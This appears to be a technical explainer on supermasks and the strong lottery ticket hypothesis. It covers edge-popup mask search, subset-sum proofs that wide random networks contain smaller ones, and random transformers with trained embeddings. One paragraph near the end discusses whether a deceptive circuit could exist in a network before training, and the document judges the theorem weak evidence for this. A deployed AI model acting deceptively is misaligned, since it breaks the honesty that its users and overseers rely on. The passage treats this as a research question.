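Here Z is the input to the connection, I is the weighted sum at the receiving unit, and α is the learning rate. The score rises if the connection's contribution, w · Z, would push the sum in the direction that lowers the loss.

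Edge-popup's formula is a straight-through estimate of the gradient. The true gradient is zero because a weight is either in or out of the network, so a tiny change in its score usually changes nothing. The estimate ignores the selection step and treats the score as if it multiplied the weight directly, so a zeroed weight can still gain score and return to the network.

For example, suppose a single unit has four incoming connections and keeps the two with the highest scores. Its output is the sum I, the target is 2, the loss is ½(I − 2)², and α is 0.05. At first it keeps A and C, so I = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and ∂L/∂I = −2. Each score then changes by 0.1 · w · Z.

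| Connection | Z | w | Old score | Change | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.5 | 0.60 (kept) | +0.05 | 0.65 (kept) |
| B | 2 | +0.5 | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.60 (kept) |
| C | 1 | −0.5 | 0.55 (kept) | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| D | 3 | +0.5 | 0.20 | +0.15 | 0.35 |

When B replaces C, the output rises to 1.5 and the loss falls from 2 to 0.125, although no weight has changed. Ramanujan and colleagues proved that such a swap lowers the loss on the current batch if the rest of the subnetwork stays fixed and the loss is smooth enough for a linear approximation.

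The rule can still miss the best mask. In the example, keeping A and D would give exactly 2. But if the updates continue, D's score overtakes A's while B's stays ahead of both, so the output becomes 2.5. The error then changes sign, D drops out again, and the output keeps alternating between 1.5 and 2.5. Real searches average over many images, but *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) also warns that straight-through estimates can bias the search and slow it down.

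### Results on ImageNet

Ramanujan and colleagues applied edge-popup to large image networks, keeping 30 percent of the weights. They used either Gaussian weights or signed constants, which have random signs but the same magnitude within a layer. They froze the scale and shift of the batch normalization layers at their defaults. As a control, they trained a randomly chosen 30 percent of the weights. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent.

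| Network | Mask on Gaussian weights | Mask on signed constants | Random 30%, weights trained | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 61.71 | 68.6 | 73.5 | 76.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 66.15 | 72.3 | 76.1 | not reported |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 67.95 | 73.3 | 76.5 | 78.1 |

The masked Wide ResNet-50 keeps 20.6 million weights and reaches 73.3 percent accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. This is the best-known result in the field, but the search had 69 million weights to choose from, and training all of them gives 78.1 percent.

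The control is arguably more informative, because it uses the same network and the same number of connections. Learning the values of randomly chosen connections gave 76.5 percent accuracy, slightly higher than the 73.3 percent from choosing the connections and leaving their values random.

### Width, density and weight distribution

A wider network gives the search more subnetworks to choose from. On CIFAR-10, Ramanujan and colleagues widened a network with six convolutional layers until a subnetwork with half its random weights did as well as the full network after training. Having more surviving weights is only part of the reason. When they held the number of surviving weights constant, wider parent networks still gave better subnetworks. (Mathematicians have since proved that wide enough random networks contain good approximations of any given smaller one.)

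Keeping between 30 and 70 percent of the weights worked best. A subnetwork with too few weights cannot do much, and one with nearly all of them is still practically a random network. Ramanujan and colleagues also point out that the number of possible masks is largest when half the weights are kept. For example, a layer of ten weights has 252 masks that keep five of them but only ten that keep one.

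Edge-popup used the same density in every layer, which may not be ideal. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) varied the overall density and the density of each layer in a small fully connected network that classified pictures of clothing. Accuracy ranged from 18.6 to 84.4 percent. Trying many densities and keeping the best means fitting a few more settings to data.

Accuracy also depends on the distribution of the random weights. It fell sharply when Ramanujan and colleagues replaced Gaussian weights scaled by Kaiming He's rule with Xavier weights, whose standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √2, or with uniform weights. That rule assumes that all the connections are present. Keeping only 30 percent of them cuts the variance of each neuron's summed input to 30 percent of the intended value, and multiplying the weights' standard deviation by √(1/0.3), about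 1.83, restores it. This correction made no visible difference on CIFAR-10 but helped considerably on ImageNet.

Signed constants beat Gaussian weights by 5 to 7 percentage points on ImageNet. One likely reason is that many Gaussian weights are close to zero and contribute little even if the mask keeps them. So the search never adjusts a weight, but its success depends on a weight distribution chosen with some care. Even then, edge-popup is usually less accurate than ordinary training. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025), which searches for masks without gradients, found edge-popup noticeably less accurate than training on every dataset tested.

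### How much information a mask can hold

A mask contains no weight values, but it can contain a great deal of information. Specifying which fraction p of N weights to keep takes up to N · H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.3, H(p) is 0.88, so the mask on the Wide ResNet-50 can hold up to 0.88 × 69 million, or about 61 million bits. Gradient descent on labelled photographs set all of them. A label that picks one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, so the labels of ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs take about 12 million bits, or about a fifth of the mask's capacity.

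This is an upper limit. Many different masks probably work about equally well, in which case the data determine far fewer than 61 million bits. But the limit is high enough that the network could have learned a lot even though no weight was trained.

The random weights contain no information about the data. A random number generator can regenerate them from a short seed, so the seed and the mask are enough to rebuild the network. The mask takes up about 7.6 megabytes, while storing 69 million weights at the usual 32 bits each takes 276 megabytes.

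### Is masking a form of training?

There is a strong case that searching for a mask is a form of training. In ordinary gradient descent, a weight changes by −α · (∂L/∂I) · Z. Edge-popup's score update is the same expression multiplied by w. It needs the same labels and the same backward pass, and Ramanujan and colleagues ran it for 100 passes over the data, as many as in ordinary training. With signed constants, each connection can only be zero or its constant, so the search amounts to training a network with extremely coarse weights.

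*Multicoated Supermasks Enhance Hidden Networks* (Okoshi, López García-Arias et al., 2022) describes earlier work that used one random network for several tasks by learning a separate mask for each. The weights were the same for every task, so whatever was specific to a task must have been in its mask.

The results do show that accurate classification doesn't require finely adjusted weights. Neither the size nor the sign of any surviving weight in edge-popup depends on the data. Ramanujan and colleagues also cite work by Adam Gaier and David Ha, who searched for network designs that work when all the weights share one value, whatever that value is. Their networks reached about 92 percent accuracy on MNIST, which must have come almost entirely from the wiring.

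However, a network can do without trained values only when it has plenty of spare weights. The random Wide ResNet-50 had to be three times the size of the ResNet-34 that its masked subnetwork matched. Training also helps after the search, as Ramanujan and colleagues found when they trained the weights that edge-popup had selected and accuracy rose from 73.3 to 76.9 percent.

That was barely above the 76.5 percent they got from training a random selection, so edge-popup's subnetworks are not winning tickets in Frankle and Carbin's sense. The chosen wiring is useful mainly with the particular random values used in the search. Christopherson and colleagues saw something similar in their small network. Their best masks gave over 82 percent accuracy before weight training and about 83.5 percent after it, while masks from two older pruning methods started near chance and also trained to above 83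 percent.

Masking looks like a form of training that adjusts which connections exist instead of how strong they are. A successful mask therefore shows only that the search could build a good network from the random weights, which is a weaker conclusion than a successful linear readout supports.

### Giving the weights more freedom

Several later methods improve accuracy by learning limited changes to the surviving weights. The simplest change is to flip signs. *Training highly effective connectivities within neural networks with randomly initialized, fixed weights* (2020) did this instead of masking, keeping every connection and learning only whether to multiply its weight by +1 or −1. *Peek-a-Boo* first runs a low-compute search for a subnetwork and then learns to transform its remaining weights. It reports that the resulting networks easily outperform subnetworks found by masking alone.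 Because the second step can make up for a mediocre mask, the method doesn't need edge-popup's more compute-intensive search.

Okoshi and colleagues also let the magnitudes of the weights vary. They noticed that many scores in edge-popup still have nonzero gradients after the mask has nearly stopped changing, so the search leaves some information unused. Their multicoated supermask uses the same scores to make several nested masks, each keeping fewer weights than the one before, and adds the masks together. With seven masks, a weight kept in all of them counts seven times as much as one kept only in the first.

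A ResNet-101 with seven such masks reached 76.46 percent on ImageNet and took up 9.0 megabytes, while a fully trained ResNet-50 reached 77.1 percent and took up 98 megabytes. The masks now determine the relative sizes of the weights, and the accuracy gain came largely from learning these magnitudes again. Okoshi and colleagues also trained the scale and shift of batch normalization. As they added masks, signed constants lost their advantage over Gaussian weights, perhaps because the nested masks could correct for weights that were too small.

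### Better searches

Other researchers looked for better single masks. *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) repeated the search for supermasks on CIFAR-10, using a network with six convolutional layers. Zhou and colleagues' method of sampling masks did not give competitive results once the mask removed more than half the weights. A method that gradually turns soft masks into binary ones reached 75 percent accuracy with at most 25 percent of the weights.

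Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, avoid the straight-through estimator in a similar way. They multiply each frozen weight by a gate

z = max(0, min(1, μ + ε)),

where ε is random noise and μ is a learned number. Because the gate can take any value between 0 and 1, gradients can pass through it. A penalty on the expected number of open gates pushes the network to use fewer weights. After the search, they remove the noise and keep a weight only if its μ is positive.

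On CIFAR-10, a masked Wide ResNet-50 reached 88 percent accuracy with 90.5 percent of its weights removed. Edge-popup reportedly reached the same accuracy with only half the weights removed. That accuracy is modest. Okoshi and colleagues got 93.5 percent from the smaller ResNet-18, using nested masks that kept 40 percent of the weights. They got 94.1 percent by training all its weights.

The gates also worked on vision transformers. A random Swin transformer with half its weights removed reached 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.3 percent for a trained one. A larger design, ViT-base, reached 76 percent with 90 percent of its weights removed. Earlier work, cited in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025), had already masked a one-layer random transformer.

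Christopherson and colleagues' method, double-scoring, lets each layer end up with its own density without anyone having to set it. It gives each layer a second set of dummy scores that belong to no weights. The method selects a fixed number of the highest scores, and a selected dummy score adds no weight to the subnetwork. When they requested a mask that removes 95 percent of the weights, the search removed 90 percent and reached 78.0 percent accuracy. Ordinary edge-popup, set to remove 90 percent, reached 77.7 percent. The masks were about equally good at equal density in this comparison, so the main benefit of double-scoring is less tuning. The main experiments used small networks and only 5,000 training images.

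### Masks as compressed images

A mask can also encode a single image. *LotteryCodec* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a compression system in which the sender and receiver generate the same random network from a shared seed. The sender searches for a mask that makes the network output the desired image, then transmits the mask instead of the weights. Each mask entry takes at most one bit, while a weight in comparable systems usually takes more than 13. Like the deep image prior, the method fits a network to one image at a time.

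To test the mask separately, Wu and colleagues took C3, an existing system that trains a small network for each image, and replaced that network with a masked random one. On ten photographs, four-layer random networks matched or beat the trained one when their layers were more than 64 units wide.

The full system also fits a compact description of the image and a small ordinary network that guides the random one, so its compression does not depend on the mask alone. On a set of 41 photographs, the system needed up to 9.8 percent fewer bits than VTM, a strong conventional compression program, for the same quality. The best systems trained on large image collections still compress better, but they need about a hundred times as many operations to decode an image.

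## Why a large random network contains any given small one

Searches such as edge-popup have found accurate subnetworks in many large random networks. Mathematicians have since proved for several architectures that, with high probability, a wide enough random network contains a close copy of every smaller network of a given shape, and that a mask can isolate each copy. Researchers still call this result the strong lottery ticket hypothesis.

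The proof builds each copy one weight at a time from sums of random numbers, so it also shows in what sense the random network contains the copy. This matters for the claim that training only selects abilities a network already has.

### What the theorem guarantees

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved the first version. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SUBSETSUM*, greatly reduced the width it requires. In their version, the small network, or target, has l layers of weights and computes

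f(x) = W_l σ(W_{l−1} … σ(W₁x)),

where σ is ReLU. For simplicity, suppose every layer has d units. No weight matrix W may lengthen a vector (its spectral norm is at most 1), and the inputs x have length at most 1.

The random network has 2l layers of weights, all drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Its hidden layers alternate between the target's width, d, and a larger width of

C · d · log(d²l / min(ε, δ)).

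Here ε is the largest allowed output error, δ is the allowed probability of an unsuitable random draw, and C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. With probability at least 1 − δ, every target of this shape has a mask that brings the random network's output within ε of the target's on every allowed input.

The random weights are drawn before the target network is chosen, and the same draw has to contain every target of a given size. If some network of that size recognizes dogs, a suitable random network contains a copy of it, as well as a copy of the network that gives the opposite answers.

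### Copying one weight

The simplest target is a single weight w, which turns an input x into wx. To copy it, the random network uses a layer of hidden units. A hidden unit with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v contributes v · σ(ux). When x has the same sign as u, this equals (v · u)x, so the unit acts like a single weight v · u. Otherwise it contributes zero.

The mask determines which hidden units stay connected. The connected units copy w if the products v · u add up to w among the units with positive u, and separately among the units with negative u. Choosing the mask therefore means solving two subset sum problems, each of which involves finding some of the numbers in a list that add up to a given value.

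George Lueker proved in 1998 that subset sums of a short list of random numbers can approximate any value in a fixed range. If a list contains at least C log(2 / min(ε, δ)) numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, where C is a constant, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every value between −½ and ½ is within ε of some subset's sum.

Counting subsets makes this plausible. A list of n numbers has 2ⁿ subsets, while the range that holds most of their sums grows only as √n. Each additional number roughly halves the average gap between neighbouring sums, so three or four more make it about ten times smaller. Counting alone doesn't prove the result, because the sums share many terms and might bunch together, but Lueker's proof rules that out.

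The products v · u cluster near zero rather than being uniformly distributed, but their probability density is at least about 0.35 everywhere between −½ and ½. About a third of them can therefore be treated as uniform draws from that range. Pensia and colleagues showed that Lueker's result still holds in this case, with a larger constant. The same reasoning applies to Gaussian weights.

### An example with eight random numbers

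Suppose eight draws between −1 and 1 give

0.834, 0.581, 0.292, 0.117, −0.049, −0.468, −0.655 and −0.913,

and the target weight is 0.45. These numbers have 2⁸ = 256 subsets, counting the empty one. The sums range from −2.085 to 1.824, with an average gap of 0.015.

| Allowed choice | Best numbers to keep | Sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | All eight | −0.261 | 0.711 |
| One number | 0.581 | 0.581 | 0.131 |
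| Two numbers | 0.292, 0.117 | 0.409 | 0.041 |
| Any subset | 0.834, 0.581, −0.049, −0.913 | 0.453 | 0.003 |

The best subset is more than 40 times as accurate as the best single number. The same draws work for other targets. For −0.2, adding −0.655 to that subset gives −0.202. But good subsets are rare, and only two of the 256 sums come within 0.01 of 0.45.

Pensia and colleagues tested the idea on a trained network with 500 hidden units that recognized handwritten digits. They replaced each of its 397,000 weights with a sum of numbers chosen from a fresh list of about 21 random ones. The new network had the same test accuracy as the original, 97.19 percent. Solving all the subset sum problems took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

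### From one weight to a whole network

A layer with d inputs and d outputs has d² weights. Copying each weight with its own hidden units would take d² groups of units, but Pensia and colleagues use only d groups. They mask the first random layer so that each hidden unit receives only one input, which gives one group per input. The mask on the second random layer gives each output its own subset of every group. All the outputs share the same hidden units, so the required width is about d · log(d²/ε) instead of d² · log(d²/ε).

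The next step is to add up the errors over the layers. Suppose each copied layer has an error of at most ε/2l for an input of length 1. Neither the target's weight matrices nor ReLU can increase the distance between two signals, so later layers do not amplify the errors from earlier ones. The copied signal can become slightly longer than it should be, by a factor of up to 1 + ε/2l per layer, and the next layer's error grows in proportion. The total error is then at most

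Σ (1 + ε/2l)^(i−1) · ε/2l = (1 + ε/2l)^l − 1 < e^(ε/2) − 1 < ε,

where i runs from 1 to l and ε is less than 1. With three layers and ε = 0.06, for instance, each layer may be off by 0.01, and the total error is at most 0.0303.

### How wide the random network has to be

Malach and colleagues had used the same two-layer replacement for each weight, but they looked for single hidden units whose weights were already close to the right values. Such units are rare when ε is small, so this takes a very wide network. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, give the required width of each added layer as about

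(64 d⁵l² / ε²) · log(2d²l / δ).

For a target with three layers of 100 units, and ε and δ both equal to 0.01, that is about 9 × 10¹⁷ units. Pensia and colleagues' formula gives about 1,500 units times the constant C.

Orseau and colleagues independently found a logarithmic bound. They build each weight from pieces of different sizes, much as binary notation does. For example, 0.45 is about 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/128 + 1/256. Very small pieces are rare among uniform draws, so they used a distribution with many more weights near zero. They conjectured that uniform weights would work too. Pensia and colleagues proved this, with a width smaller by a factor of d.

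Orseau and colleagues also removed the limit on how much the target network's layers can amplify a signal. Without this limit, errors can grow exponentially with depth, so each copied weight may have to be exponentially more precise. But the number of random units needed per weight grows only logarithmically with the precision, so removing the limit multiplies that number by roughly l, the number of layers in the target.

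Pensia and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better, using a counting argument. Suppose the targets are linear functions, each given by a d by d matrix that never lengthens a vector. At least (1/2ε)^(d²) of these matrices are more than 2ε apart from one another, so a masked network can be within ε of only one of them. A random network with m weights has at most 2^m masks. To contain a copy of any given matrix with probability at least one half, it must satisfy

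2 · 2^m > (1/2ε)^(d²), or m > d² · log₂(1/2ε) − 1.

For ε = 0.01, this means about 5.6 random weights for each target weight. The bound holds for any distribution of random weights. For two-layer random networks, it gives a width of at least a constant times d · log(1/ε), which matches the upper bound except for a term that depends on log d. It is not yet known whether the upper bound is also close to the best possible for deeper networks.

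The lower bound holds because the random weights contain no information about the target, so the mask has to encode all of it, with at most one bit per entry.

### Removing whole units

Removing individual weights is much more powerful than removing whole units. Malach and colleagues proved that removing units from a network with one hidden layer is essentially equivalent to training a linear readout on random features. If one method can fit a function with a network of reasonable size, so can the other. Yehudai and Shamir's theorem implies that neither method can efficiently approximate even a single ReLU unit with many inputs.

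Masking individual weights avoids this limitation because it changes the features that the hidden units compute. A hidden unit that originally receives all d inputs may receive only one after masking, and the next layer can combine such units into a new weighted sum.

### Sparse and partly frozen networks

The original lottery ticket hypothesis was about small subnetworks, but the logarithmic theorem does not guarantee small ones. *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Natale, Ferré and colleagues, 2024) points out that when the random network is as small as Pensia and colleagues allow, the mask has to keep a constant fraction of its weights. The much larger networks of Malach and colleagues contain copies of the target network with about as many weights as the target itself.

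To cover the cases in between, Natale and colleagues studied subset sums that must use exactly k of the n random numbers. They proved that, for a given target value, a suitable subset exists with at least some fixed probability if

n ≥ c · log₂(k/ε) / H(k/n),

where H is the entropy function that gives the capacity of a mask and c is a constant. Sparse masks need longer lists because there are fewer of them. Of the subsets in the example above, 70 contain four numbers but only 28 contain two, and the best pair had an error of 0.041. Keeping 1 percent of the numbers instead of half takes roughly 12 times as many random numbers, since H falls from 1 to 0.08. Natale and colleagues also proved a lower bound that almost matches their results for whole networks.

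Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2024), in *Partial Search in a Frozen Network is Enough to Find a Strong Lottery Ticket*, fixed part of the mask at random before the search, permanently removing some weights and locking others into the subnetwork. The locked weights contribute a fixed amount to each sum, and the free weights must supply the rest. In the example, locking in 0.292 and removing −0.049 leaves 64 subsets. The best one gives 0.443, an error of 0.007 instead of 0.003.

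Otsuka and colleagues proved that a wide enough network still contains the required copies. They used a construction by Rebekka Burkholz, so their random network needs only one more layer than the target, instead of twice as many layers. According to Natale and colleagues, this shallower construction needs more weights overall.

Freezing weights reduces the computation needed for the search, since only the free weights need scores. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with 80 percent of the weights frozen, edge-popup worked best when the target density was in the middle of the range the frozen weights allowed. The number of possible masks is also largest there.

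### Convolution and attention

Two groups extended the theorem to convolutional networks in 2022. In these networks, a mask has to remove the same connections at every position, or the features would no longer move with the object. Damien Ferbach and colleagues then proved a version for equivariant networks, whose outputs change in a predictable way when the input is shifted, rotated or otherwise transformed. They write each layer as a weighted sum of fixed equivariant maps and mask the coefficients of the sum, so the result is equivariant whatever the mask removes. Natale and colleagues added guarantees on sparsity to this version, with ordinary convolutional networks as a special case.

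Removing whole blocks of a convolutional network speeds up computation more than removing scattered weights, but it is harder to analyse. Each choice changes many weights at once, so the proof needs subset sums of vectors instead of single numbers. The existing result requires a random network polynomially larger than the target.

Transformers posed a different problem. An attention layer computes a query vector and a key vector for each token and compares them through an inner product. If x and y are the vectors of two tokens, the comparison is

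xᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ y / √n,

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices and n is the length of the query and key vectors. Masking a single random matrix cannot approximate an arbitrary matrix, because each entry offers only a choice between its random value and zero. So copying the two matrices separately does not work.

*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* solves this by copying the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. The two random matrices then act like the two layers that replace one target layer in the earlier proofs, so attention needs no additional layers. The value and output matrices, which come after the comparison, also form a product, so the same approach works for them. For tokens described by d numbers and a layer with H attention heads, n has to be on the order of d · log(H d^(3/2) / ε), regardless of the length of the text. The theorem extends to complete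 transformers, but only those without the normalization layers that ordinary ones contain.

In a test on a small synthetic task, the error of the copied attention layer fell as 0.8 · e^(−0.06n), where n is the length of the vectors, so increasing n by about 12 halved the error. This agrees with the logarithmic bound. The experiment used subset sums to construct the masks from a known target.

The theorem concerns which subnetworks exist, but its proof also helped a search find better ones. Attention divides its comparison of queries and keys by √n, and the proof compensates by making the random query and key weights larger by a factor of n^(1/4). The researchers tried this in three sizes of GPT-2, where the factor is about 2.8, using edge-popup to find masks for ordinary text. The larger weights gave subnetworks with lower loss, and the best factor in all three models was close to the one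 from the proof.

### Finding the mask

If the target network is known, the search separates into a small subset-sum problem for each weight, so the difficulty of subset sum for long lists is not the main obstacle. A list of 21 numbers has about two million subsets, which a computer can check quickly. This is why Pensia and colleagues could copy a whole trained network.

The proof therefore starts from a target whose weights are already known. It guarantees a copy of a trained network, but it works just as well for a target with random weights, and the experiment with complete transformers used an untrained target. The copied digit network could recognize digits because the original had been trained to.

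Without a target, the search has only data to work from, and it must solve for all the weights together instead of one at a time. In the example, 2 of the 256 subsets were close enough to 0.45. If ten weights each had the same odds, a random mask would get all ten right about once in 10²¹ attempts. An algorithm can do better by following gradients, but Malach and colleagues showed that no efficient algorithm can find the best mask for every possible dataset, unless some widely held assumptions in computer science are wrong. An algorithm that found the best mask for a random three-layer network would also find a nearly optimal two-layer network, and finding one is already known to be hard. Pensia and colleagues therefore describe the problem as NP-hard in the worst case.

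Ordinary training has the same worst case and still works on photographs and text, so this result does not mean that masks cannot be found in practice. But the theorem does not establish which searches succeed. When Pensia and colleagues ran edge-popup on networks with about the same number of weights but different wiring, the accuracies clearly differed, although they had expected the networks to contain similarly good approximations. Natale and colleagues note that nobody has proved that any efficient method finds such subnetworks reliably.

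Edge-popup can also succeed without finding the copies that the theorem describes. The masked Wide ResNet-50 of Ramanujan and colleagues was as accurate as a trained ResNet-34, but it may have computed a quite different function. A search needs to find only one of the many masks that work, whereas the theorem guarantees a copy of every possible target.

### What does "contains" mean?

Malach and colleagues concluded that masking a random network is fundamentally as powerful as optimizing its weights. Orseau and colleagues asked whether pruning might be the most important thing gradient descent does. Both ideas fit a popular view of training, in which a random network already contains a subnetwork that does fairly well at the task, and training strengthens that subnetwork while weakening the rest.

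*Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an online review, points out that this picture goes beyond the original evidence. Frankle and Carbin showed that certain subnetworks train well on their own. They only conjectured that gradient descent finds such subnetworks in the full network, and did not test this directly.

John Wentworth (2021), in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, doubted that today's networks contain circuits for recognizing dogs before training. One reply cited the logarithmic theorem as evidence against his view, since a random network only modestly larger than the circuit has enough subnetworks to include it. Wentworth clarified that a random network is unlikely to contain a neuron that reliably responds to dogs. It may contain a subnetwork that would recognize dogs if a mask isolated it, but until someone applies the mask, the subnetwork's neurons also receive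 signals from the rest of the network and do not respond to dogs in particular.

In the numerical example, the eight numbers add up to −0.261 without a mask, so measuring the unmasked network would not reveal the target of 0.45. The online review also notes that a single neuron's output generally combines exponentially many subnetworks.

The discussion of Wentworth's post includes a thought experiment about a network in which every pair of units has many connections, with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A mask could turn this network into any circuit with the same number of units, but it would be odd to say that the original network contained anything useful. The construction of Orseau and colleagues is close to a random version of it. Another reply compared the claim to a sculptor's remark that the statue was already inside the stone. The lower bound on width supports the comparison, because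 the mask has to encode a full description of the target.

The line between finding a circuit and building one is less clear. One participant argued that requiring a single dog-detecting neuron is too strict. If a weighted sum of existing neurons detects dogs, gradient descent can easily find the weights, so it seems fair to say the network already contained the information, as with a successful linear readout. Masking individual weights in the earlier layers goes further toward building a circuit.

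Wentworth proposed that the "tickets" are instead all the functions that the linearized network can represent, and that training approximately selects one that fits the data. Gradient descent can carry out this kind of selection, unlike selection by masks, and researchers can test the proposal by comparing trained networks with their tangent kernels. Such comparisons have given mixed results, and a reply pointed out that the proposal cannot explain feature learning.

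Interest in this question comes partly from AI safety. If training mostly selects among circuits already present in the network, a deceptive circuit might be available from the start instead of having to develop gradually. The strong lottery ticket theorem is weak evidence for this concern. It implies that if a deceptive circuit of a given size exists, some mask would isolate it in a large enough random network. But the same is true of every harmless circuit of that size, and the theorem gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find one rather than another.

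## Random transformers with trained embeddings

Zhong and Andreas trained only the embeddings of a random transformer, the vectors that turn symbols into inputs and outputs back into symbols. They left all its other weights at their random values, whereas masking removes some of a random network's weights to get it to do a task. The transformers with trained embeddings added ten-digit numbers and looked up items in long lists with perfect accuracy.

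Zhong and Andreas concluded that transformers, in a sense, implement some algorithms before training. But the trained embeddings can hold a lot of information, so they may contain much of the solution.

### Embeddings, attention and unembedding

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens. Its embedding layer looks up one vector for each token and another for the token's position, and adds them. The number of entries in each vector is the network's width.

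Each middle layer has two parts. Attention updates every token's vector with a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones, giving the most weight to tokens whose keys match its query. An MLP, a small fully connected network, then transforms each vector separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. At the end, the unembedding scores each possible answer by comparing the last token's vector with a vector for that answer, then turns the scores into probabilities.

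The main networks of Zhong and Andreas had two middle layers and a width of 1,024, which gave about 25.2 million frozen weights. The trained vectors contained about 90,000 to 630,000 numbers, depending on the task. Even the parenthesis task, which has only four symbols, required training 90,112 numbers, because 81,920 of them described positions.

### Four algorithmic tasks

In modular addition, the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 199. In the needle-in-a-haystack task, it reads up to 30 marker-value pairs, then sees one marker again and must give its value. The other tasks are adding two ten-digit numbers and deciding whether a sequence of up to 60 parentheses is balanced. The table gives median test accuracy in percent over ten random draws.

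| Task | Embeddings and unembedding trained, width 1,024 | Same, width 16 | All weights trained, width 16 | Only unembedding trained, width 1,024 | Only input embeddings trained, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100 | 1.3 | 97.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Needle in a haystack | 100 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 17.7 | 100 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100 | 26.6 | 67.5 | 27.3 | 100 |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100 | 87.3 | 100 | 92.3 | 100 |

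Width matters much more when the middle layers are random. A fully trained network of width 16 nearly solves modular addition, but one of the same width with random middle layers barely beats guessing. Masking random weights instead of training them similarly requires a network with more weights than a trained one would need.

Training only the unembedding fits a linear readout to random features. On modular addition, this readout fitted 47.9 percent of the training sums but did no better than chance on new ones, so the middle layers do not make the answer linearly accessible when the embeddings are random. Its 92.3 percent accuracy on parentheses is less impressive because a transformer whose attention simply added up all earlier tokens reached 97.3 percent.

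Training only the input embeddings was enough for three of the four tasks. The fourth, modular addition, also required training the readout. How symbols are embedded therefore seems to matter more than how results are read out.

The architecture also contributes. On ten-digit addition, a random transformer with suitable embeddings did better than a fully trained LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time. The LSTM got only 53 percent.

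### Memorization and stories

Random transformers did much worse when there was no simple rule to apply. In one test, Zhong and Andreas assigned a random value to each of 262,144 pairs of integers and trained networks of width 128 to memorize the values. The fully trained network got 80.5 percent right and stored 2.88 bits per trained parameter, while the random one got 4.5 percent right and stored 0.41 bits.

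Randomly drawn weights cannot contain arbitrary associations in advance, so the second network had to store everything it memorized in its embeddings. It had fewer trained parameters than the first network, and each stored only about a seventh as much. The frozen layers evidently limit how well the network can use what its embeddings contain.

The gap was also large on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models. A random transformer of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for full training. These losses correspond to the average uncertainty of choosing among about 14 and 4 equally likely tokens, respectively. The random transformer had about 10 million trained parameters, but a fully trained network of width 32 did about as well with only 0.7 million.

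The random transformer's text was still mostly grammatical and stayed on topic. Given the opening of a story about a boy called Max and his tower of blocks, it continued with the tower falling and Max hurting his knee, then gradually became less coherent. Two-layer random transformers had lower losses than four-layer ones.

### Subspace selection

Zhong and Andreas attribute the successes to what they call subspace selection. A network of width 1,024 can represent tokens in many directions, and its random layers act differently on each. Training the embeddings steers the activity into a few directions in which the layers already do roughly what the task requires.

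A simplified case shows how much freedom this gives. Suppose the middle of the network were a single random matrix R with 1,024 rows and columns, and the task were to multiply k numbers by a small k by k matrix M. Let the columns of A be any k independent input directions. The columns of RA are then almost certainly independent too, so some output encoding B satisfies

B · R · A = M

exactly. The encodings can turn almost any R into any small linear map, and R contributes nothing specific to the task. Real transformer layers are nonlinear, so the encodings cannot undo their effects so easily. But the tasks also need nonlinear steps, which encodings alone cannot supply.

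The algorithmic tasks need few dimensions. To check parentheses, for example, a transformer can count +1 for each opening and −1 for each closing one. The sequence is balanced if the running total ends at zero and never falls below it. One attention layer can average these values over all positions so far, which gives the running total divided by the position. A second layer can find the position with the lowest average, choosing the latest if there is a tie. The sequence is balanced if that position is the last and its average is zero. For "())(", the totals are 1, 0, −1 and 0, so the lowest average is at the third position and the sequence is unbalanced. Zhong and Andreas give similar constructions for the other tasks, including one for modular addition that needs only six dimensions.

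In modular addition, the ten most important directions held 64 percent of the variation in activity after the random transformer's first layer, compared with about 1 percent if the variation were spread evenly. The ten most variable units held only 3 percent, so the computation was not confined to a small group of units, whereas masking might confine it to one.

In the other three algorithmic tasks, however, the fully trained networks were more concentrated than the random ones after the first layer. On the needle task, ten directions held 84 percent of the variation in the trained networks, compared with 30 percent in the random ones. On memorization and stories, the random networks were more concentrated and also performed badly, which fits the idea that they have trouble using many dimensions at once.

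Zhong and Andreas tested this limit more directly with circuit imitation, in which they trained the embeddings of one random transformer to reproduce the outputs of other small random transformers with widths from 4 to 128. The error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 and then to 32. A mask can copy a target of any fixed size, weight by weight, if the random network is wide enough. Trained embeddings can't do this, although they can choose where in the network a computation takes place.

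### Training scales, shifts and biases

Other designs train a small number of values inside the random layers. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) froze everything in image networks except the scale γ and shift β that batch normalization applies to each feature. Training can then strengthen, weaken or shift a random feature, but cannot change the filter that produces it.

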